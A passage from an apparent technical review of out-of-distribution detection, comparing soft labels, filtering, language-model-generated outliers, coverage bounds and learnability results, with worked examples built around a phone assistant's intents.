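Lang and colleagues found a similar problem with the mixed feature vectors of Zhan and colleagues. They plotted the mixtures for CLINC150, banking queries and programming questions, and in each case some lay inside clusters of known intents. This is expected, since one mixture in ten takes at least 95% of its value from a single request. The plots compress many dimensions into two, so they don't show how often the overlap occurs. *DROID* (2025) still trains on such mixtures on the grounds that they lie outside the known clusters, but this is unlikely to be true of those that come almost entirely from one request.

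### Replacing the outlier label with a soft label

Lang and colleagues' remedy, ASoul, keeps the doubtful examples but gives them soft labels, which divide the probability between the known intents and the reject class. They assume that examples with similar features should have similar labels.

The encoder first turns every real request and generated outlier into an embedding of length 1. A contrastive loss on the real requests brings those with the same intent together. Each example x_j then gets a weight a_j according to its similarity to the generated outlier x:

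a_j = exp(z · z_j / 0.1) / Σ_k exp(z · z_k / 0.1)

Here z is the embedding of x, and z_j is that of x_j. An example whose similarity is 0.3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. The new label combines the weighted average of the examples' labels with the original outlier label:

smoothed label = 0.11 × outlier label + 0.89 × Σ_j a_j × label_j

Suppose flashlight requests have 70% of the weight for "turn on the flashlight please", Wi-Fi requests have 10% and generated outliers have 20%. The smoothed label is 62.3% flashlight, 8.9% Wi-Fi and 28.8% outlier.

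Two classification heads on the same encoder then refine each other's labels. Each head's label is 90% the smoothed label and 10% the other head's prediction. If the other head predicts 90% torch, 2% Wi-Fi and 8% outlier, the final label is about 65% torch, 8% Wi-Fi and 27% outlier. Training on this label no longer teaches the detector to reject the request. At test time, the detector averages the two heads' predictions and applies a boundary around each class.

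Lang and colleagues compared hard and soft labels for four kinds of generated outlier. The table gives percentage accuracy on CLINC150, counting a rejected outlier as correct.

| Training outliers | Hard labels, 25% known | Soft labels, 25% known | Hard labels, 75% known | Soft labels, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited phrases | 89.8 | 90.6 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Mixed features | 89.8 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
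| Sentences decoded from a latent space | 30.5 | 32.4 | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Sentences from other datasets | 45.6 | 50.7 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

Accuracy rose in every row. The largest gain for edited phrases or mixed features came from mixed features on banking queries with 25% of intents known, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.4%. With 75% known, however, soft labels lowered the F1 score for outliers from 72.0% to 69.0% when the training outliers were edited banking queries. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, so the detector became better at recognising known intents but worse at finding outliers.

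The third row follows the method of Zheng and colleagues, and Yinhe Zheng is an author of both papers. Its result is surprisingly poor, since boundaries alone reached 87.6% with 25% of intents known. But here the decoded sentences were used to train a reject class, while Zheng and colleagues designed them for an entropy penalty.

Outlier labels provide most of their benefit only when they depend on the particular example. With mixed features and 25% of CLINC150's intents known, moving a small, equal share of each outlier label to every known intent gave 90.4% accuracy. The two heads without the smoothed labels reached 91.7%, and the full method reached 92.7%.

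The assumption behind soft labels is risky for text. "Turn on the heating please" may have nearly the same embedding as the torch request, and would then get a label that is mostly "torch", although it is a real outlier. Soft labels could therefore weaken the signal from the near outliers that are hardest to detect. Lang and colleagues could have used the 1,000 annotated sentences to check how often this happens, by comparing the soft labels of the real outliers with those of the mislabelled ones, but they report only the resulting detection scores.

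### Weighting and filtering doubtful outliers

Another option is to give doubtful examples less influence or discard them. In *Energy-based Unknown Intent Detection with Data Manipulation*, Ouyang, Ye and colleagues (2021) assign importance weights to generated outliers. A low weight reduces the harm from "turn on the flashlight please", but unlike a soft label, it doesn't train the classifier to associate the request with the torch intent.

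Chen and Yu, in *GOLD* (2021), use a vote. They start with a small set of real outlier dialogues, replace one of the user's utterances with a sentence from another dataset, and keep the result if at least two of three existing detectors call it an outlier. Without the vote, the score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 on STAR, a set of dialogues about everyday tasks, where some of the borrowed questions overlapped with supported subjects. (The paper labels this score AUROC, but 0.39 would be worse than guessing and fits the AUPR values reported elsewhere in it.)

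A vote can remove synonyms because the detectors should classify them as familiar. But like OodGAN's similarity filter, it can also remove real outliers. For example, it removes "turn on the heating please" if two of the three detectors accept it.

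## Outliers written by language models

A pretrained language model can write "turn on the heating please" without a gradient from the classifier, and unlike POG, it isn't limited to the words in the supported requests. But choosing a prompt is difficult, because asking for unusual text may produce nonsense, and asking for a new kind of request may produce a supported intent in different words.

### Sampling improbable outputs

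Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2022), in *On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models*, sampled low-probability outputs from a generator that already imitates the in-distribution data, without modifying it or specifying what the outliers should contain. They used these outputs as the outliers in ordinary outlier exposure, for both images and text.

One of the image generators was a BigGAN, a large GAN, trained on CIFAR-100. During training, the generator's random input numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. To get outliers, the experimenter draws them from a wider distribution. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.goe*, part of a software library for outlier detection, the published set contains 50,000 images, and users can choose between standard deviations of 2 and 50. About 5% of the numbers lie outside the range from −2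 to 2 when the standard deviation is 1, compared with 32% when it is 2 and 97% when it is 50. The generator therefore receives inputs that almost never occurred in training.

The generator may turn an unusual input into an ordinary image, such as a picture of a truck. At a standard deviation of 50, many images are likely to be so distorted that a classifier learns little from rejecting them.

A language model provides probabilities for words directly, so raising the sampling temperature can produce less probable text. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 for "torch", 1.9 for "Wi-Fi" and 0 for "Bluetooth", a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "Bluetooth" from 7% to 16%, but also raises that of words that make no sense in the sentence. Probability measures how common a sentence is, not which intent it has. "Kindly illuminate my torch" is a rare way to make a supported request,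 while "turn on the Bluetooth please" is common in general text but is an outlier for this phone.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that their outliers improved detection on several image and text datasets, including ImageNet. They also report that models trained with these outliers tended to be more robust than models exposed to uniform noise. Noise is a weak comparison because a classifier can easily learn to recognise it without learning anything about natural outliers.

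In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, the same group (Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) sampled about 10,000 BigGAN images and used the classifier's gradient to change each pixel value by a fixed amount, in the direction that lowers the energy of the logits. Lower energy makes an image seem more familiar, so the classifier trains on outliers that it would be more likely to accept. Detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was better than with the unchanged images or with images altered by random noise. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy on the known classes fell only from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Detection remained harder when the outliers looked more like the known data. For text, adding this gradient step would bring back the word-choice problem that a pretrained generator avoids.

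### Asking for new classes by name

Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, asked for new classes instead of improbable text. They wanted outliers that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. Their method, CoNAL, first gets the names of possible new classes from a language model and then gets examples of them:

1. Give GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, an instruction and the names of the known classes, and let it continue the list. For news, the instruction is "Generate a diverse list of news genres", followed by known labels such as "World" and "Sports".
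2. Repeat this five times and combine the results, because a single continuation tends to stay within one narrow subject.
3. Remove synonyms of the known labels with an online thesaurus.
4. Pick one of the remaining labels at random. Show GPT-J, a smaller language model with 6 billion parameters, one labelled example from each known class, followed by the new label, and let it write an example.
5. Repeat the fourth step until there are 100,000 examples.

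For the phone assistant, GPT-3 might continue "Wi-Fi, torch, alarm, music" with "Bluetooth, camera, flashlight". The thesaurus should remove "flashlight" as a synonym of "torch". GPT-J's prompt would then contain one example request for each of the four intents and the new label "Bluetooth", and GPT-J would write a request for that label. The examples demonstrate the style of a request to the assistant, and the label sets the topic.

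The thesaurus works only when class names are ordinary words. It removed 21% of the labels generated for a dataset of emotions but only 2% for news, where genres can overlap without being synonyms.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by withholding one or more classes from training and using them as the outliers. They deleted the names of the withheld classes from GPT-3's lists, in case the language models had seen the test data during pretraining. They believe this deletion makes the results conservative, since a real user would want GPT-3 to predict the right class.

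However, deleting a category's name withholds only that category from the generator, not closely related ones. When "sadness" was withheld, the remaining labels included "despair" and "disappointment". GPT-J's example for "despair" was about loving one's friends but sometimes feeling "not good enough", which could easily count as sadness.

### A loss for doubtful outliers

GPT-J doesn't always follow the label, so some of the examples belong to known classes. The confidence loss treats them as outliers anyway and trains the classifier to be completely unsure about them. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a contrastive confidence loss, which only requires the classifier to be less confident on generated outliers than on real examples:

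loss = average of −log p(correct class) on real data + λ · average of max(0, c(outlier) − c(real example))

Here c is the highest class probability, and λ is 1. The second average covers every pair made of one outlier and one real example in a training batch, so 40 of each give 1,600 pairs. A pair contributes nothing if the real example already has the higher confidence. Otherwise, training lowers the outlier's confidence and raises the real example's.

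Suppose a batch contains three real requests on which the phone assistant's classifier is 98%, 96% and 90% confident. The table shows the penalty for one generated outlier at different levels of classifier confidence. The confidence loss is calculated assuming that the other three intents share the remaining probability equally.

| Confidence on the outlier | Contrastive penalty | KL term of the confidence loss |
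|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.043 | 2.89 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 1.70 |
| 85% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |

If the generated outlier is actually a torch request, such as "turn on the flashlight please", the contrastive penalty allows the classifier to stay 85% confident about it, but the confidence loss lowers its confidence until each intent has a probability of 25%.

The same tolerance is a disadvantage for real outliers. The penalty disappears once every real request in the batch has higher confidence than the outlier, even if the difference is one percentage point. Small changes in new inputs could then give an outlier higher confidence than a real request.

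### What CoNAL improved

Xu and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on a total of 14 splits from four datasets. TREC-10 contains questions sorted by type of answer, AGNews contains news items, and Emotion contains tweets. In TACRED, the task is to identify the relation between two people, organisations or other entities in a sentence. The table gives AUROC in per cent. Every row except the first uses the contrastive loss.

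| Outliers in training | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 |
| Wikipedia text | 81.0 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-J, no new labels | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 |
| CoNAL | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-J, true name of the withheld class | 92.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 51.2 |
| Real examples of the withheld class | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 |

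CoNAL raised the average AUROC from 71.1% to 79.4%. The best earlier method in the comparison, an ensemble of classifiers each trained without one of the known classes, averaged 73.9%.

Most of CoNAL's gain doesn't depend on naming new classes. In the third row, the prompt to GPT-J contained one example from each known class and an instruction such as "Generate a news headline", but no labels. This raised the average by 6.8 points to 77.9%, compared with CoNAL's gain of 8.3 points. Text that resembles the known data but varies in subject seems to provide much of the benefit.

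Knowing the true name of the withheld class raised the average only from 79.4% to 80.6%, while real examples of that class raised it to 88.0%. In these tests, then, the text GPT-J wrote for each label limited performance more than the choice of labels did. But the true name may also have added little because GPT-3's lists still contained labels with similar meanings, such as "despair" when the withheld class was "sadness".

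On TACRED, CoNAL was barely better than guessing. About 90% of the examples GPT-J generated had to be discarded because they didn't contain exactly one subject and one object. The classifier may also have learned a misleading shortcut. If only one known relation paired a person with a company, for example, the classifier could assign that relation to any sentence containing such a pair. Avoiding this shortcut requires training on outliers with the same kinds of entity but a different relation.

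Xu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of a classifier that may decline to answer. Accuracy normally falls as the classifier answers a larger share of the inputs, and the area under the curve of accuracy against share answered summarises this trade-off. Every answer to an outlier counts as wrong. CoNAL raised the area from 89.3% to 92.3%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa-large, a larger pretrained classifier, raised it by 2.8 points without any generated outliers, almost as much as CoNAL did. CoNAL still helped the larger classifiers on average, but by less.

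The area improved on all four datasets with only 1,000 generated examples, and it improved with every generator that Xu and colleagues tried, including one with 125 million parameters. Using GPT-J instead of GPT-3 to name the classes lowered average AUROC only from 79.4% to 78.7%, although GPT-J took 100 attempts instead of five. Naming classes with GPT-3 cost a few cents, and generating 100,000 examples took several hours on one graphics processor.

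### When generated outliers damage accuracy

The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of outliers. Outlier exposure, which pushes predictions on outliers towards the uniform distribution, gave very different results with generated and real outliers. The table gives the AUROC for both losses.

| Outliers | Loss | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNAL | Contrastive | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 |
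| CoNAL | Uniform | 74.2 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 53.5 |
| Real | Contrastive | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 |
| Real | Uniform | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 |

With real outliers, the uniform loss was better everywhere, by 26 points on TACRED. With generated outliers, the uniform loss reduced accuracy on TREC-10's known classes from 96.6% to 71.3%, while the contrastive loss kept it at 96.4%. The contrastive loss therefore protects the classifier from bad outliers but benefits less from good ones.

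Xu and colleagues attributed the uniform loss's weaker results to generated examples that resemble the known classes. To test this, they mixed increasing amounts of held-out data from the known classes into real TREC-10 outliers. Accuracy fell with the uniform loss but stayed stable with the contrastive loss.

TREC-10 was especially vulnerable because its known classes are very broad and its training set is small. When Xu and colleagues checked the generated labels by hand, 52% described a known class. There were also only about 2,800 training questions, against 100,000 generated ones. CoNAL trains for 5,000 steps with 40 real examples each, so it passes through 2,800 questions about 71 times but through the generated set only twice. If the uniform loss used a similar schedule, the classifier could memorise its real training questions and treat every other question as an outlier. It would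 then give a new question about a known class an almost uniform prediction, and the top class could easily be wrong.

Two further tests fit this explanation. The damage on TREC-10 grew with the number of generated examples. On AGNews, the uniform loss normally lowered accuracy by only half a point, but the drop exceeded 35 points when Xu and colleagues made the training set small enough. Even then, the contrastive loss lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

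Errors were common on AGNews too. 82% of GPT-3's labels named a new class, but only 41% of the examples that GPT-J wrote for them belonged to a new class, and 50.5% belonged to a known one. Without any label, 26% of the examples belonged to a new class. GPT-J could imitate the style of a news item, but often didn't write about the subject it was given.

GPT-J's 41% error rate is higher than the 39% that Lang and colleagues found for edited phrases, though the datasets and annotators differ. GPT-J is very weak by today's standards, and a current model would almost certainly follow a label such as "food" more reliably, so the figure describes generation in 2022. But a better model doesn't solve the problem of overlapping classes, because a well-written article about the food industry could still be a business article.

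### Outliers from Llama 3

Abbas and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger generator, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. It wrote near outliers in one stage and far outliers in two stages. They then trained a smaller language model as a classifier with a reject class for the generated text, so the detector could run without the large model.

The experiments used nine pairs of in-distribution data and outliers. In several pairs, the in-distribution data came from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. With school maths problems from GSM8K as the outliers, the detector trained on generated examples had an FPR95 of 0.0%. These problems are very different from online comments, and a detector could probably recognise them by their numbers alone. With ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people, FPR95 was 12.7%. Training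 on real ToxiGen examples lowered it to 4.8%, so the generated examples were useful but did not fully replace the real ones.

The results were much worse for near outliers. BeaverTails contains questions and answers labelled with different kinds of harm, such as violence or drug abuse. Abbas and colleagues used some kinds as known classes and others as outliers. On two such splits, generated outliers gave an FPR95 of 55.8% and 66.4%, while real ones gave 22.0% and 50.6%.

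In the first split, more than half of the errors with generated outliers seem avoidable, because a classifier trained on real outliers makes far fewer. In the second split, the FPR95 stays above 50% even with real outliers. The kinds of harm may overlap too much for the classifier to separate them, or the labels may be inconsistent, and better generated outliers could not fix either problem. For example, an answer about how to threaten someone with an illegal weapon could fit more than one category.

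Training on generated outliers can also lower accuracy on the known classes. Abbas and colleagues describe in-distribution accuracy as high overall, but on one split it fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. If the whole decrease came from wrongly rejected inputs, the classifier moved about 15 of every 100 known inputs from their correct classes to the reject class. This resembles what happened on TREC-10. Training with a reject class, unlike CoNAL's contrastive loss, treats every generated example as a definite outlier, even one that belongs to a known class.

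They also applied the method to training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning of language models. The reward model learns from examples of good and bad answers, and its scores may be unreliable for kinds of answer that those examples don't include. An outlier detector could flag such answers before their scores influence the language model's training.

### What the prompt gives away

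A prompt can reveal what kind of outlier the test uses even if the prompt contains no outliers. Abbas and colleagues present their method as removing the need for an outside source of outliers, but that doesn't guarantee that the test outliers are unforeseen.

With GSM8K, for instance, an experimenter could ask Llama 3 for many school maths problems and train the classifier to reject them. An FPR95 of 0.0% would show that Llama 3 can imitate maths problems well enough to train a detector for them. This would be useful to a developer who expects maths questions but has no examples. The score would not show that the detector rejects computer code, recipes or anything else the developer hadn't thought of.

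The same score would be stronger evidence if the prompt described only the online comments and asked for text unlike them. Maths problems would then be one of many kinds of text the model could write, so the detector would have had to learn something more general than what maths problems look like.

If the BeaverTails prompt named the harm categories used as near outliers, the FPR95 of 55.8% was measured on an easier task than detecting an unexpected category, where the error rate would probably be higher. If the prompt did not name them, part of the gap to real outliers could come from Llama 3 writing about the wrong kinds of harm. The detection scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

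Xu and colleagues generated one set of outliers using the true name of the withheld class and another without it. The name added only 1.2 points to average AUROC, which suggests that their method, CoNAL, did not depend on knowing the test category. But the withheld classes came from the same dataset as the known classes, so an instruction such as "news genres" already narrowed the possibilities a great deal. Naming the category could help much more if the known classes were online comments and the outliers were school maths.

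Hendrycks and colleagues used a stricter rule for real outliers, training and tuning their detectors without access to the test distribution. Applied to written prompts, this rule would exclude the names and descriptions of the test categories as well as examples from them.

### Later uses of language models

More recent methods also use language models to generate classes near the known ones. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes one called ODPC, in which a language model uses the meanings of the known classes to create "peer classes" that are not among them. These classes then stand in for real outliers during training. For the phone assistant, Bluetooth would be a natural peer of Wi-Fi. The survey also describes EOE, which uses a language model's knowledge to improve detection without real outliers.

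A generator given only the known classes may still produce the test categories, since a strong language model may have seen a public dataset and its full list of labels. This is harmless for a user, but in an experiment it can make the detector seem better prepared for new products than it is. CoNAL partly addresses this by deleting the withheld names, though closely related names remain.

Checking the generated text is also difficult. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) deals with requests that a language model writes as extra training data for known intents, not as outliers. The method averages the embeddings of a few real examples for each intent, and treats a generated request as ambiguous if its embedding is closer to another intent's average than to the average for the intent it was written for. For example, "Have the torch come on at seven", written for the torch intent, might be closer to the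 average for the alarm intent.

A similar check could catch some bad outliers. If a model writes a request for the new class "camera" that is closer to the torch requests than to a few good camera requests, the developer could discard it. Like OodGAN's similarity filter, though, the check could also remove useful near outliers such as the Bluetooth request.

*DROID*, a recent intent detector, trains on mixed feature vectors and text from SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, instead of outliers written by a large language model. Producing these outliers takes little compute and requires no prompt. Its results were most stable with about 500 of each type per training epoch.

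A language model can also serve as the detector. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports a study of the LLaMA models by Liu and colleagues, which found that a simple score based on the angle between embeddings was highly effective at detecting outliers. Fine-tuning on in-distribution data could improve detection further. Such a detector needs no outliers for training, so it is a demanding baseline for methods that train on written outliers. But it has to run a large model on every input, whereas Abbas and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use the large model only to prepare the training data.

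## Whether generated outliers cover the ones a detector meets

A detector can reject every outlier that a language model writes and still accept unsupported requests from users. The risk depends partly on coverage, which is how well the generated outliers represent real ones.

### Measuring coverage

Let p(x) be the probability that a real outlier is the input x, and q(x) the probability that a generated outlier is. Coverage is the probability that the two distributions share:

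coverage = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no input can come from both. The shortfall, 1 − coverage, is the total variation distance. This is also the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that a detector accepts are one such set, so:

miss rate on real outliers ≤ miss rate on generated outliers + (1 − coverage)

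Suppose half the outliers reaching the phone assistant are about Bluetooth, 30% are about heating and 20% are about football. Of the generated outliers, 50% are about Bluetooth, 10% are about heating and 40% are jumbles of words. Coverage is 50% + 10% = 60%, which leaves 40% uncovered, so a detector that misses 5% of the generated outliers misses at most 5% + 40% = 45% of the real ones. If the two distributions didn't overlap, the limit would be 105%, which is uninformative because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

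Counting by subject gives higher coverage than counting by exact sentence. Hardly any generated sentence matches a user's request word for word, so coverage of exact sentences is close to zero. The inequality also holds for feature vectors and detection scores, where coverage is at least as high as for exact sentences because different sentences can have the same score. But measuring coverage of vectors or scores requires a sample of real outliers, which the developer lacks.

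A detector may still work when coverage is low, because a classifier may generalise to outliers unlike those it trained on. For example, the house-number classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues got better at rejecting emojis after training on photographs of scenery. But with low coverage, a good result on generated outliers guarantees little about real ones. If 70% of real outliers resemble the generated ones, and the detector misses 5% of those and 60% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%. Halving the 5% miss rate lowers the total only to 19.75%, while halving the share of real outliers that don't resemble the generated ones, from 30% to 15%, lowers it to 13.25%.

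No generator can produce every possible outlier. POG's vocabulary of about 5,800 words allows 5,800¹⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁷, strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, there would still be 4 × 10¹⁷ sentences. Zheng and colleagues trained their detector on 15,000. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), a study of image detectors, also describes it as unlikely that a training set of outliers can fully characterise what is anomalous.

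### Why boundary outliers might be enough

Lee and colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by generating only the outliers nearest the data. If a detector rejects everything in a thin shell around the known classes, and also rejects everything further out, its training doesn't need to include distant outliers. The generated outliers could then cover almost none of the ones the detector meets, and it would still catch them all.

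This argument holds only if the boundary around supported requests is closed. Suppose each request is represented by a single number, and supported requests lie between 0 and 10. Training on outliers at 11 teaches the classifier to reject high numbers, but it may still accept −5 or −500. To close the boundary, the training set needs outliers on both sides, for example at −1 and 11.

The number of outliers needed to surround the data grows quickly with the number of features. In two dimensions, six evenly spaced outliers are enough to put one within 30 degrees of every direction from the centre of the data. In d dimensions it takes at least 2^d, which is about a million for 20 dimensions and 10³⁰ for 100. Real data may vary in far fewer directions, but Lee and colleagues' GAN had trouble surrounding even two clusters of points in a plane. Outliers around the outside also don't cover gaps within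 the data. If the encoder places the Bluetooth request between the torch requests and the Wi-Fi requests, the boundary has to exclude that gap too.

The classifier must also extrapolate correctly. One that copies the label of the nearest training example will reject an input at 500, because the outlier at 11 is nearer than the normal example at 10. A neural network trained with the confidence loss may have low confidence at 11 and high confidence again at 500, like the one Vernekar and colleagues tested on their two clouds.

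### What in-distribution data can guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, 2022) study when an algorithm can learn to detect outliers from in-distribution data alone. They consider pairs of distributions, one for known inputs and one for outliers. The algorithm receives n labelled known inputs and no information about how common outliers will be. They call detection learnable over a collection of pairs if, as n grows, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest error its family of classifiers can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair.

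These results apply to POG and VOS as well as to a plain classifier, because a generator trained only on known inputs is part of such an algorithm. A pretrained language model adds outside knowledge, but the whole procedure still turns in-distribution examples into a detector, so a theorem about every possible kind of outlier still applies to it, and it can at best do well on the kinds that actually occur.

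Detection isn't learnable over all possible pairs of in-distribution and outlier distributions, because some pairs overlap. Suppose "make it brighter" accounts for 20% of supported requests, where users mean the torch, and 20% of outliers, where they mean a screen setting that the assistant can't change. If 10% of all requests are outliers, accepting the phrase causes errors on 2% of requests and rejecting it causes errors on 18%. If 90% are outliers, the figures are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

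Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection can remain unlearnable if the classifiers can reject any given input, can accept infinitely many inputs, and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary networks of a fixed size. In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

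When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images or ten-word strings is finite, but this is of little practical use. For example, an algorithm could meet this learnability guarantee by accepting only inputs it has already seen, but in the worst case it would need a training set about as large as the number of possible inputs.

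Fang and colleagues also found more useful conditions under which detection is learnable:

- There are only finitely many possible in-distribution datasets, and for each of them a single detector is close to optimal both on the known inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany them.
- Some classifier in the family makes no errors, and the combined density of known inputs and outliers has upper and lower limits. Outliers then can't crowd into a tiny gap that the training sample happened to miss.
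- A minimum distance separates the known inputs from the outliers, as with some far outliers. This also requires a suitable family of classifiers and a bounded input space.

They leave open whether near outliers can be detected, and conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the analysis to AUROC and reached the same conclusion, so ranking inputs instead of choosing a threshold doesn't avoid the problem. These results concern guarantees and don't predict that a detector will do badly on CLINC150.

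Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by setting no advance limit on how many examples the algorithm can draw. Even under this definition, ruling out overlap between inliers and outliers doesn't make detection learnable when the classifiers are unrestricted. Infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with any finite sample, and which new inputs are outliers depends on the pair.

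The problem is solvable if the known inputs and the outliers are at least some distance τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's general procedure then reduces to accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. With training examples at 1, 3 and 4 and τ = 2, it accepts 5.5 and rejects 7. As the sample grows, it accepts more of the known inputs and never accepts an outlier. This detector uses no outliers, real or generated. When the gap exists and the distance is meaningful, boundary outliers add no information beyond what the known inputs provide.

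Detection is also learnable in this relaxed sense if the known inputs follow a continuous distribution over a convex region that contains no outliers. A convex region includes the straight line between any two of its points, so every mixture of two known inputs is also a possible known input. Zhan and colleagues assumed the opposite about features when they labelled mixtures of known inputs' features as outliers. Each kind of generated outlier depends on an assumption about where real outliers lie, and in-distribution data can't confirm that assumption.

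### Generated outliers against real ones

When real outliers are available, an experimenter can train the same classifier once on those and once on generated ones. The table uses AUROC figures from three earlier comparisons by Hendrycks and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. The last column shows the improvement from generated outliers as a share of the improvement from real ones.

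| Generated outliers | Known data | No outliers | Generated | Real | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | CIFAR-10 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 97.2 | 16% |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 69.3 | 77.9 | 20% |
| VOS | 20 kinds of object | 83.7 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 77% |
| CoNAL | Four text datasets | 71.1 | 79.4 | 88.0 | 49% |

The real outliers differ in how closely they match the test. CoNAL's competitor was real examples of the withheld class itself, which a developer wouldn't have, so 49% is a respectable result. The GAN's competitor was a varied collection of web images that the experimenters had kept separate from the test outliers. This makes its low share harder to excuse. (In those two rows, the networks trained with real outliers had also trained with the GAN first.)

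Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make artificial outliers, which was to add noise to images. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting new outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that real datasets are effective because of their diverse variations, and a generator trained only on the known classes has no obvious source of these.

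### Searching for outliers that a detector misses

A fixed test set can also give a false impression of coverage, because it contains only some of the possible outliers of its kind. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, used a generator to look for the others. They tested more than a dozen image detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data and SVHN house numbers and CelebA face photographs as the outliers.

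They trained StyleGAN2, a GAN that turns a code of 64 numbers into a realistic image, on the outliers. The search then works as follows:

1. Start from a random code, generate its image and record the detector's score.
2. Change the code slightly and generate a new image.
3. Keep the new code if the detector finds its image more familiar. Otherwise keep it only with some probability, which falls as the image looks less familiar. This lets the search leave a dead end.
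4. After 2,000 steps, save the image that looked most familiar to the detector.

They repeated the search 5,000 times for each detector. The search needs only the detector's scores, not its gradients. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five of the detectors, first on ordinary test images and then on the images the search found.

| Detector | Outliers in training | SVHN, test set | SVHN, search | CelebA, test set | CelebA, search |
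|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | Other images | 99.7 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
| ATOM | Other images, hardest ones selected | 99.6 | 61.6 | 99.8 | 77.1 |
| CSI | None | 99.8 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 |
| SSD | None | 98.9 | 47.9 | 78.0 | 28.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | None, but tuned on the same kind | 99.3 | 16.9 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

All five detectors are within a percentage point of each other on the SVHN test set, but the search separates them by up to 72 points. Outlier exposure had apparently solved this task, yet it scored its worst generated house number as more in-distribution than about 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so any threshold that accepts 95% of those images would also accept the house number.

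The AUROC of 62% on the searched images shows that the test set missed a region where the detector fails. Those images are the worst of thousands of candidates, though, so outlier exposure may fail only rarely on ordinary house numbers. When Yoon and colleagues limited the search to simple changes to real house numbers (rotation, shifting, scaling and shear), the AUROC of outlier exposure still fell to 75.1%.

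Detectors with similar designs tended to miss the same images. CSI, which uses features learned without class labels, generally detected the images that outlier exposure missed, and vice versa. Combining two different kinds of detector might therefore detect more outliers than training one of them on more generated images, although the experiment didn't test a combination.

### Exploring outward from a few real outliers

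A developer may have a few real outliers that represent only some of the kinds a detector will meet. *SEE-OoD* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses a GAN to extend such a sample. The discriminator is also the classifier, and its outlier score is 1 minus the highest class probability. It learns to classify the known classes with a cross-entropy loss and to give the real outliers higher scores. The generator learns to produce images that also score high.

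In the printed objective, however, the classifier lowers the score of generated images. This is how a GAN's discriminator is usually trained, except that real outliers replace the real data. But it conflicts with the explanation that the classifier learns to give high scores to the regions the generator has explored. The term for generated images has a small weight, 0.001 compared with 0.1 for the real outliers, and it isn't clear exactly how these images help.

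The most relevant experiment withheld two classes from a dataset and used only one of them as training outliers. On FashionMNIST, the detector was trained with bags as outliers and then had to reject both bags and ankle boots. On SVHN, it was trained with the digit 8 as the outlier class and had to reject both 8 and 9. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught when the detector accepts 95% of known images. WOOD uses the same score without a generator, and the energy method fine-tunes an existing classifier on the real outliers.

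| Training outliers | WOOD, clothing | Energy, clothing | SEE-OoD, clothing | WOOD, digits | Energy, digits | SEE-OoD, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.1 | 69.4 | 48.3 | 52.0 | 75.8 | 46.4 |
| 16 | 56.6 | 71.2 | 98.0 | 64.1 | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| 512 | 62.6 | 72.6 | 100.0 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| 4,096 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 99.2 | 88.1 | 91.2 | 100.0 |

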